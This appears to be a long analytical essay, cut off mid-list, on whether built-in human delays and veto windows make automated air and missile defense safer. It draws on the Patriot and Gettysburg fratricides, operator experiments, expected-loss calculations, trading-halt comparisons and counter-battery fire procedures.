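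The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain awareness. They judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and thought that people at several levels could have prevented it. They based that judgment on all the information available to the captain, including facts he may not have taken in. Hawley accused the Army's 2003 board of hindsight bias, and that criticism also applies here.

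Some people had better information. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary and a weak source, describes an operator on the cruiser who identified a jet from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the report got stuck in the computer system. At 11:25 p.m., the same minute the firing began, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where an anti-ship missile had supposedly been.

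Even so, almost five minutes passed without an order to stop. Most of that time came too late to prevent either launch, but it shows that people can fail to act for several times as long as the minute in the Tornado case, even when they have the power to stop an engagement and increasingly good evidence for doing so. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The press accounts don't explain why, so it is unclear whether anyone vetoed that shot.

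Navy officers told reporters that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and had started 15 training initiatives. They had also found the IFF problem on other ships. The remedies they described were meant to give crews better evidence and teach them to use it, and none would make a crew wait longer before firing.

### Time to press the button, time to find a reason

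A crew that believes its IFF is working will treat silence as strong evidence of a missile. Suppose that with working equipment, 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft answer a challenge, and that missiles never do. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friend. If the equipment fails half the time, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile.

Suppose a crew initially thinks an object is ten times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. If IFF is working, getting no reply to a challenge should shift the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of a missile, but if IFF fails half the time, the odds should still be 5 to 1 in favor of a friendly aircraft. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will be wrongly confident that the object is a missile, and repeating the challenge won't correct them because a dead transponder can't reply.

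Stopping the shot takes about a second once someone has decided to do it, but getting evidence usually takes much longer. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence already on the display | Radio call to headquarters | Call relayed by another battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the track and read its data | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Send the question | None | 5 s | 10 s |
| Headquarters checks | None | 15 s | 15 s |
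| Receive the answer | None | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stop the shot | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 11 s | 36 s | 46 s |

By these numbers, the Tornado's minute was long enough even for a relayed call, if the crew began within 14 seconds. The 9 to 15 seconds that destroyer captains had against Houthi ballistic missiles would leave time only to check what was already on the display. The five seconds that Iron Dome's commander described in 2018 would be enough to press the button but not to read the track first.

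A designer can therefore make a short window more useful by putting the evidence on the display in advance. Loading the day's flight schedule and IFF codes before a watch might take an hour, but that hour doesn't reduce the spare time. In this example, lengthening the window from 12 seconds to 20 would give the crew no new evidence, because the quickest radio call takes 36 seconds.

### Consent and veto in experiments

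Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested these choices for the U.S. Army in a simple simulation. Twenty-four operators watched aircraft cross a radar display and had about a minute to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The computer had four clues, each correct 60 percent of the time. The operators could also use a fifth clue, the side of the screen where the aircraft appeared. It was correct 76 percent of the time, but they had to work out its value for themselves.

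In the first condition, the computer labeled nothing and the operator had to act to destroy an aircraft. The operator had more to do than in semi-automatic mode, which provides a recommendation to approve. In the second, the computer labeled every aircraft and the operator could reverse the label, in effect a veto. In the third, the computer labeled an aircraft only if at least three of its four clues agreed, and referred the rest to the operator.

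The researchers focused on aircraft for which the computer's clues split two against two. The best policy for these aircraft was to follow the fifth clue, and the table shows how often people did.

| Time between new aircraft | Operator must act | Operator can reverse | Computer refers doubtful cases | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 50% |
| 4 seconds | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 50% |

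At the slower pace, it made little difference whether the operator had to act or could only reverse the computer's decision. At the faster pace, both arrangements lost much of the benefit of having a person there, while referral kept almost all of it, probably because of the limits of the operator's attention. Each aircraft was still on the screen for a minute, but a new one appeared every 4 seconds, so the operator had only 4 seconds to spend on each. The computer's clues split evenly for about 35 percent of aircraft, so under referral a doubtful case arrived only about every 11.6 seconds, close to the pace of the easier sessions.

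The effect on accuracy was smaller than it appears in the table, because the fifth clue was wrong 24 percent of the time. At the faster pace, operators would have identified about 56 percent of these aircraft correctly when they had to act, 58 percent when they could reverse the computer, and 61 percent under referral. Of the 24 operators, 13 did better under referral than when they could reverse the computer, seven did worse and four did the same.

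Referral misses aircraft for which at least three of the four clues agree on the wrong answer, and this weakness matters for the Tornado. With clues this poor, that happened for about 18 percent of all aircraft, or 27 percent of those the computer labeled itself. Operators could still reverse those labels, but the computer didn't direct their attention to them.

The task in the study by Chinnis and colleagues was much like air defense, in that participants had a minute to judge tracks on a radar screen from imperfect clues. But the people and stakes were different, since participants were recruited through local schools and universities and paid six cents for each correct answer. Half the aircraft were hostile, whereas a real crew may wait weeks for one hostile track. Participants also learned at once whether they had been right.

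Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared the 30-second veto in the drone simulator described earlier with three versions in which the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. Twelve people took part, three for each of the four versions, and nine of them were officers or officer cadets.

The drones spent the least time waiting for operators' attention in the veto version. In the busier of two half-hour sessions, its operators also scored higher than those using a version that predicted periods of heavy workload and recommended schedule changes, but not significantly higher than those using the two simpler versions.

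During each session, new orders removed some targets from the list, but operators destroyed such targets anyway eight times, seven of them in the busier session. According to the report's summary, the veto version had more of these errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the busier session, the simplest version, where people fired the weapons themselves, also tended to have more errors. Eight errors among 12 people are too few to show whether consent or veto is safer.

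The errors show that operators can receive evidence in time and still not use it. For each target, the operators had received a red message and a sound indicating that it was off the list. In the veto version, they only had to remember the message and click a box within 30 seconds. An air defense crew has a harder job in one respect, because it must often find out what an object is, whereas the drone operators had fixed targets and a plan they had seen in advance.

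### Believing the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying too much on an automated system, such as by accepting its label despite evidence against it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

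In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, but these figures are doubtful. The researchers describe limiting the test to advice that contradicted the person's first answer. However, each cadet had five easier rounds and the AI gave advice in about four ninths of them, which makes roughly 520 trials with any advice at all, and the paper's percentages are based on 516. The total therefore seems to include people who already agreed with the advice, and counts them as rejecting it because they kept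 their answer.

Participants had about as much time as a destroyer captain would, and they too had to tell friend from foe. But they did so in an online survey, by comparing pictures with a guide. Nobody was under attack, and the cadets had not spent hours watching an empty screen beforehand.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5 percent versus 4.6 percent). This is sensible if the description is accurate. Patriot crews in 2003 had also been told to trust their system, although it had already made classification errors in tests.

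Time pressure may make automation bias more harmful without making it more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were farther off under pressure. Reading tissue samples differs greatly from air defense, and there were too few of these cases for more than descriptive statistics.

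Experiments on military targeting have found the opposite bias. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants used a replica of a real decision-support system and tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this distrust.

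Someone who rejects a recommended strike can usually reconsider it later, and approving it mainly endangers other people. An air defense crew that decides not to fire at a real missile may die within a minute. Because these incentives differ, the Israeli result may not hold on a ship or in a Patriot battery.

Operators who distrust an automatic system can also shoot down a friendly or neutral aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with a wrong identification. More time to overrule the system would not have been a safeguard in that case.

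### A minute of panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked researchers how to ensure vigilance at the right moment. Hawley quotes him describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, tends to decline when nothing happens. According to Hawley, sustained watching is hard mental work, and automation can add to it by giving operators less to do but more indicators to monitor. After a long run of correct results, operators also come to see checking as unnecessary. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who approves everything will have a nearly perfect record but will also approve the one error.

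*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that assign tasks to military units. Approval becomes more common as the system improves and as approving becomes a habit, and officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. The paper recommends recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. It doesn't test its argument experimentally, but such a record would be useful for a Patriot battery, because a crew that rejects no tracks in a year of exercises may have stopped checking them, though the system may also have made no mistakes.

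An operator whose attention has drifted must first notice that something is wrong, then work out again which aircraft are flying, what the system is tracking, and what mode it is in. Hawley calls this a scramble to get back into the loop. The crew does it during the hold-fire window, so a one-minute window may leave far less than a minute for useful thought.

Mitchell and colleagues recorded how long drones waited for an operator's attention and sorted the time by cause. Operators not realizing that a drone needed them accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the busier one. Operators with more of this waiting time tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

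The participants had something to do throughout a half-hour session, so boredom probably wasn't the main cause. The experiment didn't measure how quickly someone recovers after a long quiet watch. An air defense designer would need that recovery time to set the length of a window, and it should be measured in trained crews several hours into a shift.

### How Patriot crews trained

Vane's question led to an Army Research Laboratory project that Hawley describes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to people. U.S. Patriot units took part in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion. They successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine and destroyed friendly aircraft in the other two.

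Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Software updates did not fully fix the problem, and information about it was not added to crew training or procedures. After the 1991 war, the air defense branch continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. It also put inexperienced people in key positions at batteries and battalion command posts.

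Crews trained for air battles much as they trained to set up the equipment, by repeating drills until they could do them quickly. A crew could pass every evaluation without encountering a track the system had mislabeled. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the emphasis on "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

This kind of drill teaches an operator to use a hold-fire window for the steps that lead to firing. To veto an engagement, the operator has to know which data would contradict the label, where to find them, and how often the system errs. Hawley writes in a later paper that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

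The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that Patriot give operators more control and that simulations include confusing scenarios with surprises operators hadn't been told about. The Army changed its training, and trainees now practice on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. As of 2017, however, Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient. In tests of software upgrades, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script.

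There is some evidence that crews who expect errors reject false tracks. If Riggs's sources are right, Echo Battery did so the day after it shot down an F/A-18. Its equipment was presumably the same on both days, but its officers had just learned what a false missile looked like. Knowing about an error elsewhere had not been enough to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, which came 11 days after the Army shot down a Tornado through the same kind of mistake.

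The West Point experiment provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in practice rounds, background in AI, age and sex. They suggest that military education may explain the gap. But they surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and they couldn't separate the effect of training from differences in who applies to West Point.

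### When too many tracks arrive at once

The strongest reason to limit human supervision is a mass attack, and even Hawley accepts a high level of automation in that case. If operators distrust the automation and won't give it enough freedom to act, real missiles can get through. He considers this the reverse of the mistake Patriot crews made in 2003.

Suppose 12 ballistic missiles and one friendly aircraft, wrongly labeled as a missile, appear together. The crew has 65 seconds and needs 10 seconds to check each track, so it can check six. If the battery fires only after a check and a person's consent, it won't fire at the other seven tracks, at least six of which are real missiles. If the crew can only veto, the battery fires at every track the crew doesn't reach. If the crew picks tracks at random, it has a 46 percent chance of checking the aircraft in time.

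Adding operators helps if they can divide the tracks among them and have enough displays and radio channels. Two operators working separately could check 12 of the 13 tracks. But they could also duplicate each other's work, or each assume the other had checked a track.

More help from the computer can also make performance worse. Mitchell and colleagues report that operators performed worst with the version of the drone simulator that predicted heavy workloads. The operators tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones when they needed only to fix the next problem, and it overwhelmed them.

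The referral method that worked in 1985 is more promising, because it leaves the clear cases to the computer and gives people time for the doubtful ones. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) develops the idea with a simulated threat-evaluation task. The researchers measured how often operators correctly detected threats and raised false alarms at four levels of workload, then used those rates to design rules for referring decisions to them. The task is fairly close to air defense in form, but the researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55 percent of the tasks, including 10 of the 28 participants in the first experiment. This limits the study's use in planning for a mass attack, where designers most need to know about the operators who fall behind.

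In the 13-track example, a referral system would save the aircraft if it ranked the aircraft's track among the six most doubtful. The crew could then check those six and leave the other seven, all missiles, to automatic fire. Such a system would have had difficulty with the Tornado, which had met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile and had not answered IFF. To rank the Tornado as doubtful, the software would have needed evidence from outside the battery, such as the time and route of its return flight.

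## When waiting costs more than it saves

Whether waiting a few more seconds helps depends mainly on how likely the threat is to be real and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The expected loss

Suppose a crew waits t seconds and then fires if the track still looks hostile. The expected loss is

πL[1 − K(t)] + (1 − π)C·F(t)

where

- π is the chance that the threat is real
- L is the loss if a real threat gets through
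- K(t) is the chance of intercepting a real threat if the crew starts firing at time t
- C is the cost of a wrongful shot
- F(t) is the chance that a false track still looks hostile at time t

The first term covers real missiles that the defense fails to stop, and the second covers shots at objects that posed no threat. Waiting lowers F, but eventually it lowers K too.

K, the chance of interception, falls in steps. Waiting doesn't change it while there is still time for two shots. Once there is time for only one shot, K drops to the chance that a single shot succeeds. After the latest useful launch time, K is zero.

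In an illustrative case, each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile, so two have a 96 percent chance. The crew has time to launch both if they start firing within 5 seconds, and one if they start within 15. L and C are both 100.

| Fire after | K | F | Loss if π = 0.9 | Loss if π = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.96 | 1 | 13.6 | 71.2 |
| 5 s | 0.96 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
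| 15 s | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |

If the threat is 90 percent likely to be real, the crew should fire at 5 seconds. If it is 30 percent likely, they should wait until 15. They should not fire at once in either case, because waiting the first 5 seconds loses nothing. The best times to fire are always just before a step. A crew that fires at 10 seconds has given up the second shot but hasn't used all the time it gained in return.

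Waiting from 5 to 15 seconds pays if the odds that the threat is real, π/(1 − π), are below

(C/L) × (fall in F)/(fall in K).

Here F falls by 0.3 and K by 0.16, so the break-even chance is 65 percent if the two losses are equal. If a missile that gets through would do ten times as much harm as a wrongful shot, the break-even chance drops to 16 percent. A ship's captain who fears losing the whole crew can therefore have good reason to fire early at a track that is probably false.

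Not firing at all has an expected loss of πL. In this case, it is better than firing at 15 seconds if the threat is less than 20 percent likely to be real.

The formula assumes that a real missile always keeps looking hostile. If a 15-second check wrongly clears 5 percent of real missiles, K at that point falls from 0.8 to 0.76, and the loss for the doubtful track rises from 20 to 21.2.

The hardest number to find is π. Nine of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 were against real ballistic missiles, which suggests a value of about 82 percent. At that level, the crew in the example should fire at 5 seconds. But the sample is small and leaves out every track that crews rejected. The average also combines labels that differed in accuracy, and the only target labeled an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew that knew how rarely that label was right would have had a much stronger reason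 to wait.

### What a second shot is worth

As with the layers in Bath's formula, a missile survives N independent shots with probability (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that one shot succeeds. Atkinson and Kress write in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* that p is typically above 80 percent for modern interceptors. A second shot adds p(1 − p) to the chance of interception, which is 16 percentage points if p is 0.8 but only 9 if p is 0.9, so a crew with better interceptors loses less by waiting.

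These numbers can change in combat. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) puts Patriot's single-shot chance against Iraqi missiles in 1991 at apparently between 9 and 25 percent, and possibly lower. At 25 percent, a second shot adds 19 points, bringing the combined chance of success to about 44 percent.

Wilkening also separates failures that affect one shot from those that affect all of them, such as a missile the radar never tracks properly. If the defense has a 95 percent chance of tracking the missile, and each shot has an 80 percent chance of hitting a tracked missile, two shots stop it 91 percent of the time. No number of interceptors can raise that above 95 percent. Using a few seconds to improve a poor track can then help more than saving them for another shot.

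In shoot-look-shoot, a crew fires, checks the result, and fires again only if the missile is still coming. Two interceptors fired this way stop as many missiles as two fired together, but the crew often saves the second one. These are the average numbers used against each missile if p is 0.8, calculated with Atkinson and Kress's formula, which assumes that the crew always reads the result correctly:

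| Plan | Interceptors used | Chance the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Two together | 2 | 4% |
| One, look, one | 1.2 | 4% |
| Three together | 3 | 0.8% |
| One, look, two | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| One, look, one, look, one | 1.24 | 0.8% |

The first look saves far more than the second, so Atkinson and Kress conclude that a defender should invest in getting one look, but that paying for more may not be worthwhile. They put the price of an interceptor at $2 million to $10 million.

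A look takes time, because the first interceptor has to reach the missile before there is any result to check. If checking takes b seconds, the first shot must leave

(1 + v/u)(b + r/u) seconds

before the latest useful launch, where v is the missile's speed, u the interceptor's, and r the closest acceptable distance for an interception. The factor 1 + v/u is there because the first interception happens farther out, so that interceptor flies longer. With the earlier values for a sea-skimming missile at 300 meters per second (u = 600 meters per second and r = 2 kilometers) and a 5-second check, the first shot must leave 12.5 seconds early. At 900 meters per second it must leave almost 21 seconds early, which is more than the whole spare time.

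The crew can skip the look and fire two interceptors in quick succession. The National Research Council gave the launch rate of the Rolling Airframe Missile as one every 3 seconds. With that interval, the longest possible delays are:

| Plan | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One shot, a look, another shot | 50 s | Not possible |
| Two shots without a look | 59 s | 9 s |
| One shot | 62 s | 12 s |

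A 15-second delay does not weaken the defense against the slower missile. A 55-second delay leaves no time to check whether the first shot hit before firing again, so the defense uses more interceptors, but the chance of interception stays the same. Against the faster missile, a 10-second delay leaves no time for a second shot, and a 15-second delay leaves no time to intercept at all.

Checking the result of the first shot before firing a second is a poor safeguard for friendly aircraft. The check happens after the first interceptor has arrived, so it can only prevent the second launch.

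### Fixed delays and delays that change with the alert level

A fixed delay is easy to build, test and explain to a crew, but the right delay varies with the situation. Suppose that half the tracks a battery sees come during high alerts, when π is 0.9, and half come in quiet periods, when it is 0.3. With the numbers from the first example, the average losses are:

| Rule | High alert | Quiet period | Average |
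|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 s | 8.6 | 36.2 | 22.4 |
| Always 15 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 s on high alert, 15 s otherwise | 8.6 | 20 | 14.3 |

If commanders set the wrong alert level for a share e of each kind of track, the variable rule's average loss is 14.3 + 13.8e. The rule is therefore better than a fixed 15-second delay only if they are wrong less than about 41 percent of the time.

That margin may be less generous than it sounds, because a particular track can be friendly even when the alert is correct that an attack is under way. Fighting puts more enemy missiles in the air and also more friendly aircraft, often returning to the ship or base that the battery defends. *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets during a real Houthi attack. A commander who shortens the delay because of an attack should therefore treat tracks on a known return route differently from the rest.

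The Israeli army varied its settings in a similar way when it made Iron Dome more sensitive before the protests of 2018. *VLS Missile Mix, Firing Policy, and Deterrence Against Red Salvos*, a Naval Postgraduate School summary, reports that a U.S. Navy ship, by contrast, usually has the same firing policy for every type of threat, and that policies such as shoot-look-shoot ignore how far away the ship detected the missile and how many interceptors it has left.

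A fixed delay has the same weakness. If the radar detects the 300-meter-per-second missile at the horizon, 24.7 kilometers away, a 15-second delay is harmless. If it detects the missile at 12 kilometers, the same delay leaves no time to check the result of the first shot before firing a second, and at 10 kilometers it leaves no time to intercept the missile at all. A better rule would base the delay on the latest useful launch time for each track. The software could hold fire until the last moment that still allows two shots, and the commander could extend the hold to the last moment that allows one when real attacks are unlikely. The software would need a good estimate of the missile's speed and distance, which it may not have early in a track.

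### Mass attacks

Delays do more harm when many missiles arrive together, because the launcher can sit idle while the software waits. Suppose 20 sea-skimming missiles flying at 300 meters per second cross the horizon at once, and one launcher fires an interceptor every 3 seconds. It can fire 21 interceptors in the 62 seconds of spare time, but only 16 with a 15-second delay on every track. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, the delay raises the average number of missiles that get through from 3.8 to 7.2. The same delay would do no harm against a single missile.

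These averages assume that the defense spreads its shots evenly. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proves that this is the best it can do if it can't see the results between shots. Random assignment is much worse. In Hong's example, 21 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, face 10 missiles. An average of 0.37 missiles get through if the shots are spread evenly and 1.74 if they are assigned at random.

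Several batteries that fire at once without coordinating may come closer to the random pattern. A short wait to divide up the targets can then stop more missiles than it lets through. By Hong's formulas, 12 interceptors spread evenly over the targets do slightly better than 21 assigned at random, so the batteries could give up nine of 21 shots to coordinate and still do better.

A built-in delay runs for all tracks at the same time, but a human crew has to check them one by one, so a queue can form. If a check takes 10 seconds and a missile appears every 8, each missile waits 2 seconds longer than the one before it. The crew finishes checking the first missile 10 seconds after it appears, the second after 12 and the tenth after 28. If the defense has only 12 seconds to spare for each missile, the third check already finishes too late. With a 7-second check, no queue would form, so a small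 change in the length of a check can decide whether the defense keeps up. Missiles that arrive at irregular intervals can cause queues even when the crew is fast enough on average.

Delayed shots also bunch together. Wilkening notes that a fire-control radar can track and communicate with only so many interceptors at once, and later shots may become less accurate when too many are in the air. A delay that pushes launches into the last few seconds could therefore lower p as well as the number of shots.

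If the attack is larger than the defender's stock of interceptors, looking between shots becomes more valuable. Atkinson and Kress prove that the defender then destroys the most missiles by firing one interceptor at a time. With 100 interceptors and a kill probability p of 0.8, that destroys 80 missiles on average, while firing in pairs destroys 48. But the crew is least likely to have time to look during a mass attack.

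A fault, as well as a real attack, can produce many tracks at once, so it is risky to have the software drop the delay whenever that happens. If Riggs's sources are right, 15 false ballistic missiles appeared together on Echo Battery's screen in 2003. A rule that ended the delay at ten tracks would have removed it when the battery needed it.

### Deception and known delays

So far F has covered accidents such as noise, interference or a wrong label, some of which clear up within seconds. But an adversary might deliberately trick the defense into firing at nothing, wasting its interceptors, or shooting down a civilian or neutral aircraft and taking the blame. If the deception is designed to last, F stays high for as long as the defender can wait.

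Suppose half of all false tracks are deceptions that still look hostile at 15 seconds, and the rest behave as before. F is then 0.75 at 5 seconds and 0.6 at 15. For a threat that is 30 percent likely to be real, firing at 15 seconds now loses 48 instead of 20, while never firing loses 30. The crew should therefore hold fire, because lasting 15 seconds is no longer good evidence that a track is real. They need evidence that the deceiver doesn't control, such as a reading from a different kind of sensor or a report from someone who can see the object.

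If the defense holds fire, the adversary may instead get a real missile through among the false ones. Waiting longer doesn't solve that problem unless it brings in new evidence.

A delay can also help a real attacker who knows how long it is. Atkinson and Kress model an attacker's choice of launch range. An attacker who launches from close range leaves the defender time for only one round of shots, but risks being found and may manage fewer launches. Launching from far away allows more missiles but gives the defender up to three rounds. In the model, the better range depends on how many launches the attacker loses by moving closer and how good the interceptors are. A long built-in delay reduces the number of rounds the defender can fire at any range, so a distant attacker gets the advantage of a close launch without the danger.

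Keeping the delay secret helps only until an opponent has been able to watch the system fire a few times. Secrecy also prevents friendly pilots and neighboring units from knowing about the delay, which they might otherwise plan around.

The defense could instead vary the delay at random, for example by picking any length between 5 and 15 seconds with equal probability. If a missile leaves 10 seconds to spare, a fixed delay of 15 seconds always lets it through, while the random delay is too long only half the time. An opponent can still learn the range by observing launches, since the longest delay among ten launches averages about 14 seconds.

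Varying the delay at random also raises the expected loss when nobody is trying to exploit the delay. The expected loss is the average of the losses at each length, which can't be lower than the loss at the best length. If the crew in the first example chose between 5 and 15 seconds by tossing a coin, their expected loss would be 14.3 against the likely threat instead of 8.6, and 28.1 against the doubtful one instead of 20.

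Ending the delay at the latest useful launch time is better than keeping the delay secret or randomizing it. An attacker who knows the rule can deprive the defender of the second shot at most. But the tracks that leave the least time, including false ones, also get the least checking.

### The comparison with trading halts

Financial markets have more experience than armies with pausing fast automatic systems. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange's software then stopped trading in it for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and that the market then rallied. The company had an interest in saying so, but FOW,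 summarizing the regulators' report, also says that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose after the pause.

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) told a meeting that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders stood behind those prices than before, according to FIA, a futures industry association. WilmerHale's *Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee Recommends Transformative Market Changes* reports that an official advisory committee supported the five-second pause but doubted that it was always long enough, for example when news was driving prices. The committee's recommendations, published by the CFTC, include studying a second, longer safeguard for when five seconds fail to attract orders on the other side.

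People may change their behavior before a known trigger takes effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find that prices swing more as a market nears the level that stops trading, which makes a halt more likely. Traders rush to sell before they lose the chance. In January 2016, China introduced a trading halt for market falls of 5 percent, but soon abolished it after it took effect on two of the first four days, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. However, *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), a study of Chinese shares, reports no consensus on whether price limits attract trading or calm it.

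Chen advises regulators to match the trigger for a trading halt to how much a market normally moves, and to look for direct signs of disorder as well as a fall in price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds that a halt triggered by volatility does less harm than one triggered by a price level. A missile battery could likewise base its delay on signs that a track is doubtful, such as an impossible change of speed, instead of using the same delay for every track.

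The comparison with a trading halt fails because an exchange stops buyers and sellers together, while a built-in delay stops only the defender. An exchange can also cancel clearly mistaken trades afterward.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge part of this problem in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. They propose a treaty under which automated weapons on all sides would pause or scale back attacks when a measure of escalation rose too fast, while surveillance continued. The measure might be based on the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. They concede that war, unlike a stock exchange, has no central operator, that an aggressor could keep escalation below the threshold, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. Because the measure tracks the growth of a whole conflict, it would also have had nothing to detect in the minute before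 a Patriot battery fired on the Tornado.

### Escalation at machine speed

Supporters of such proposals worry that one mistaken shot could set off others before anyone can intervene. This risk raises C in the expected-loss formula. Suppose each hostile act has an 80 percent chance of provoking another. One mistaken shot then leads to an average of five hostile acts, including the shot itself. If a pause for checking cuts that chance to 50 percent, the average falls to two. A delay could therefore be worth more than its effect on a single engagement, provided the other side also takes time to check.

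Several recent works describe how one false engagement could start a chain of others. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines states programming "red lines" into drone forces, so that one border violation triggers a response that crosses the next line. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares interacting military systems to trading programs in a flash crash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that safeguards should preserve the chance to verify and deliberate before irreversible actions. These are scenarios and arguments by analogy, and none gives a probability for such a chain.

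The historical record is more reassuring, though it comes from slower systems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that autonomous weapons in proxy wars will cause some escalation by misidentifying targets. It also notes that the great powers avoided war throughout the Cold War because they de-escalated under high pressure, and it leaves open whether AI will make de-escalation harder or easier.

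Defense One (2015) uses the best-known case, from 1983, to argue for a "human circuit breaker". When the Soviet satellite warning system Oko malfunctioned, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, sensed that something was wrong and decided not to alert his superiors. His decision is only limited evidence for a delay in air defense. Petrov was judging a warning and did not control an interceptor, so his doubts did not use up the last seconds available for an intercept.

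Iron Dome's launches at machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in March 2018 led to a brief escalation. The interceptors hit nobody, but the Israeli army responded to the false alarm by firing tank shells into Gaza. The army said it took fire at Israeli territory seriously, which Gross reads as a sign that it may have believed the exercise was aimed at Israel. An army official nevertheless described the situation with Gaza as routine, and the escalation stopped there.

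## Delaying return fire at the launch site

Return fire can't stop a projectile that has already been launched. A rocket fired from 10 kilometers away lands after about 45 seconds, and shells fired back at the launcher would take about as long to arrive even if the guns fired instantly. The risk of delaying return fire is that the launcher will drive off and fire again from somewhere else.

### From a shell in the air to a fire mission

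A counter-battery radar scans the sky just above the horizon. When a shell rises through its beam, the radar measures the shell's position several times, and a computer fits a curve to the measurements. The computer then extends the curve backward to the ground to find the launch point and forward to find the point of impact.

For example, a shell might be 500 meters above the launcher, climbing at 200 meters per second and moving horizontally at 250. Without air resistance, its upward speed at launch was √(200² + 2 × 9.81 × 500), or about 223 meters per second. It took 2.4 seconds to slow to 200, so the launcher is about 590 meters behind it horizontally. The shell will land 11.4 kilometers from the launcher in another 43 seconds.

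Real systems also account for air resistance and, with rockets, for the time the motor burns. They also need the height of the ground at the launch point. *ATP 3-09.12* (2015), a U.S. Army counterfire manual replaced by a new edition in 2021, has radar operators correct that height from a contour map when necessary. A height error of 20 meters moves the calculated launch point by 20 meters if the shell left at 45 degrees, and by 55 meters if it left at 20 degrees.

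The radar reports the launch point, the predicted impact, the projectile's speed and how strongly it reflects radar. *Counterfire at the Corps and Division* (Gonzalez, 2024) recommends sending every such report to one counterfire headquarters with full authority to decide whether to shoot. A fire direction center then works out the firing data and sends commands to the guns, according to an older U.S. Marine Corps manual.

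### Where the mission can pause

Commanders decide some of the pauses in advance by drawing zones on the radar's map. The Army manual describes three:

- A critical friendly zone covers a unit or place that the commander most wants to protect.
- A call-for-fire zone covers a known or suspected enemy firing position, so that friendly guns can answer quickly.
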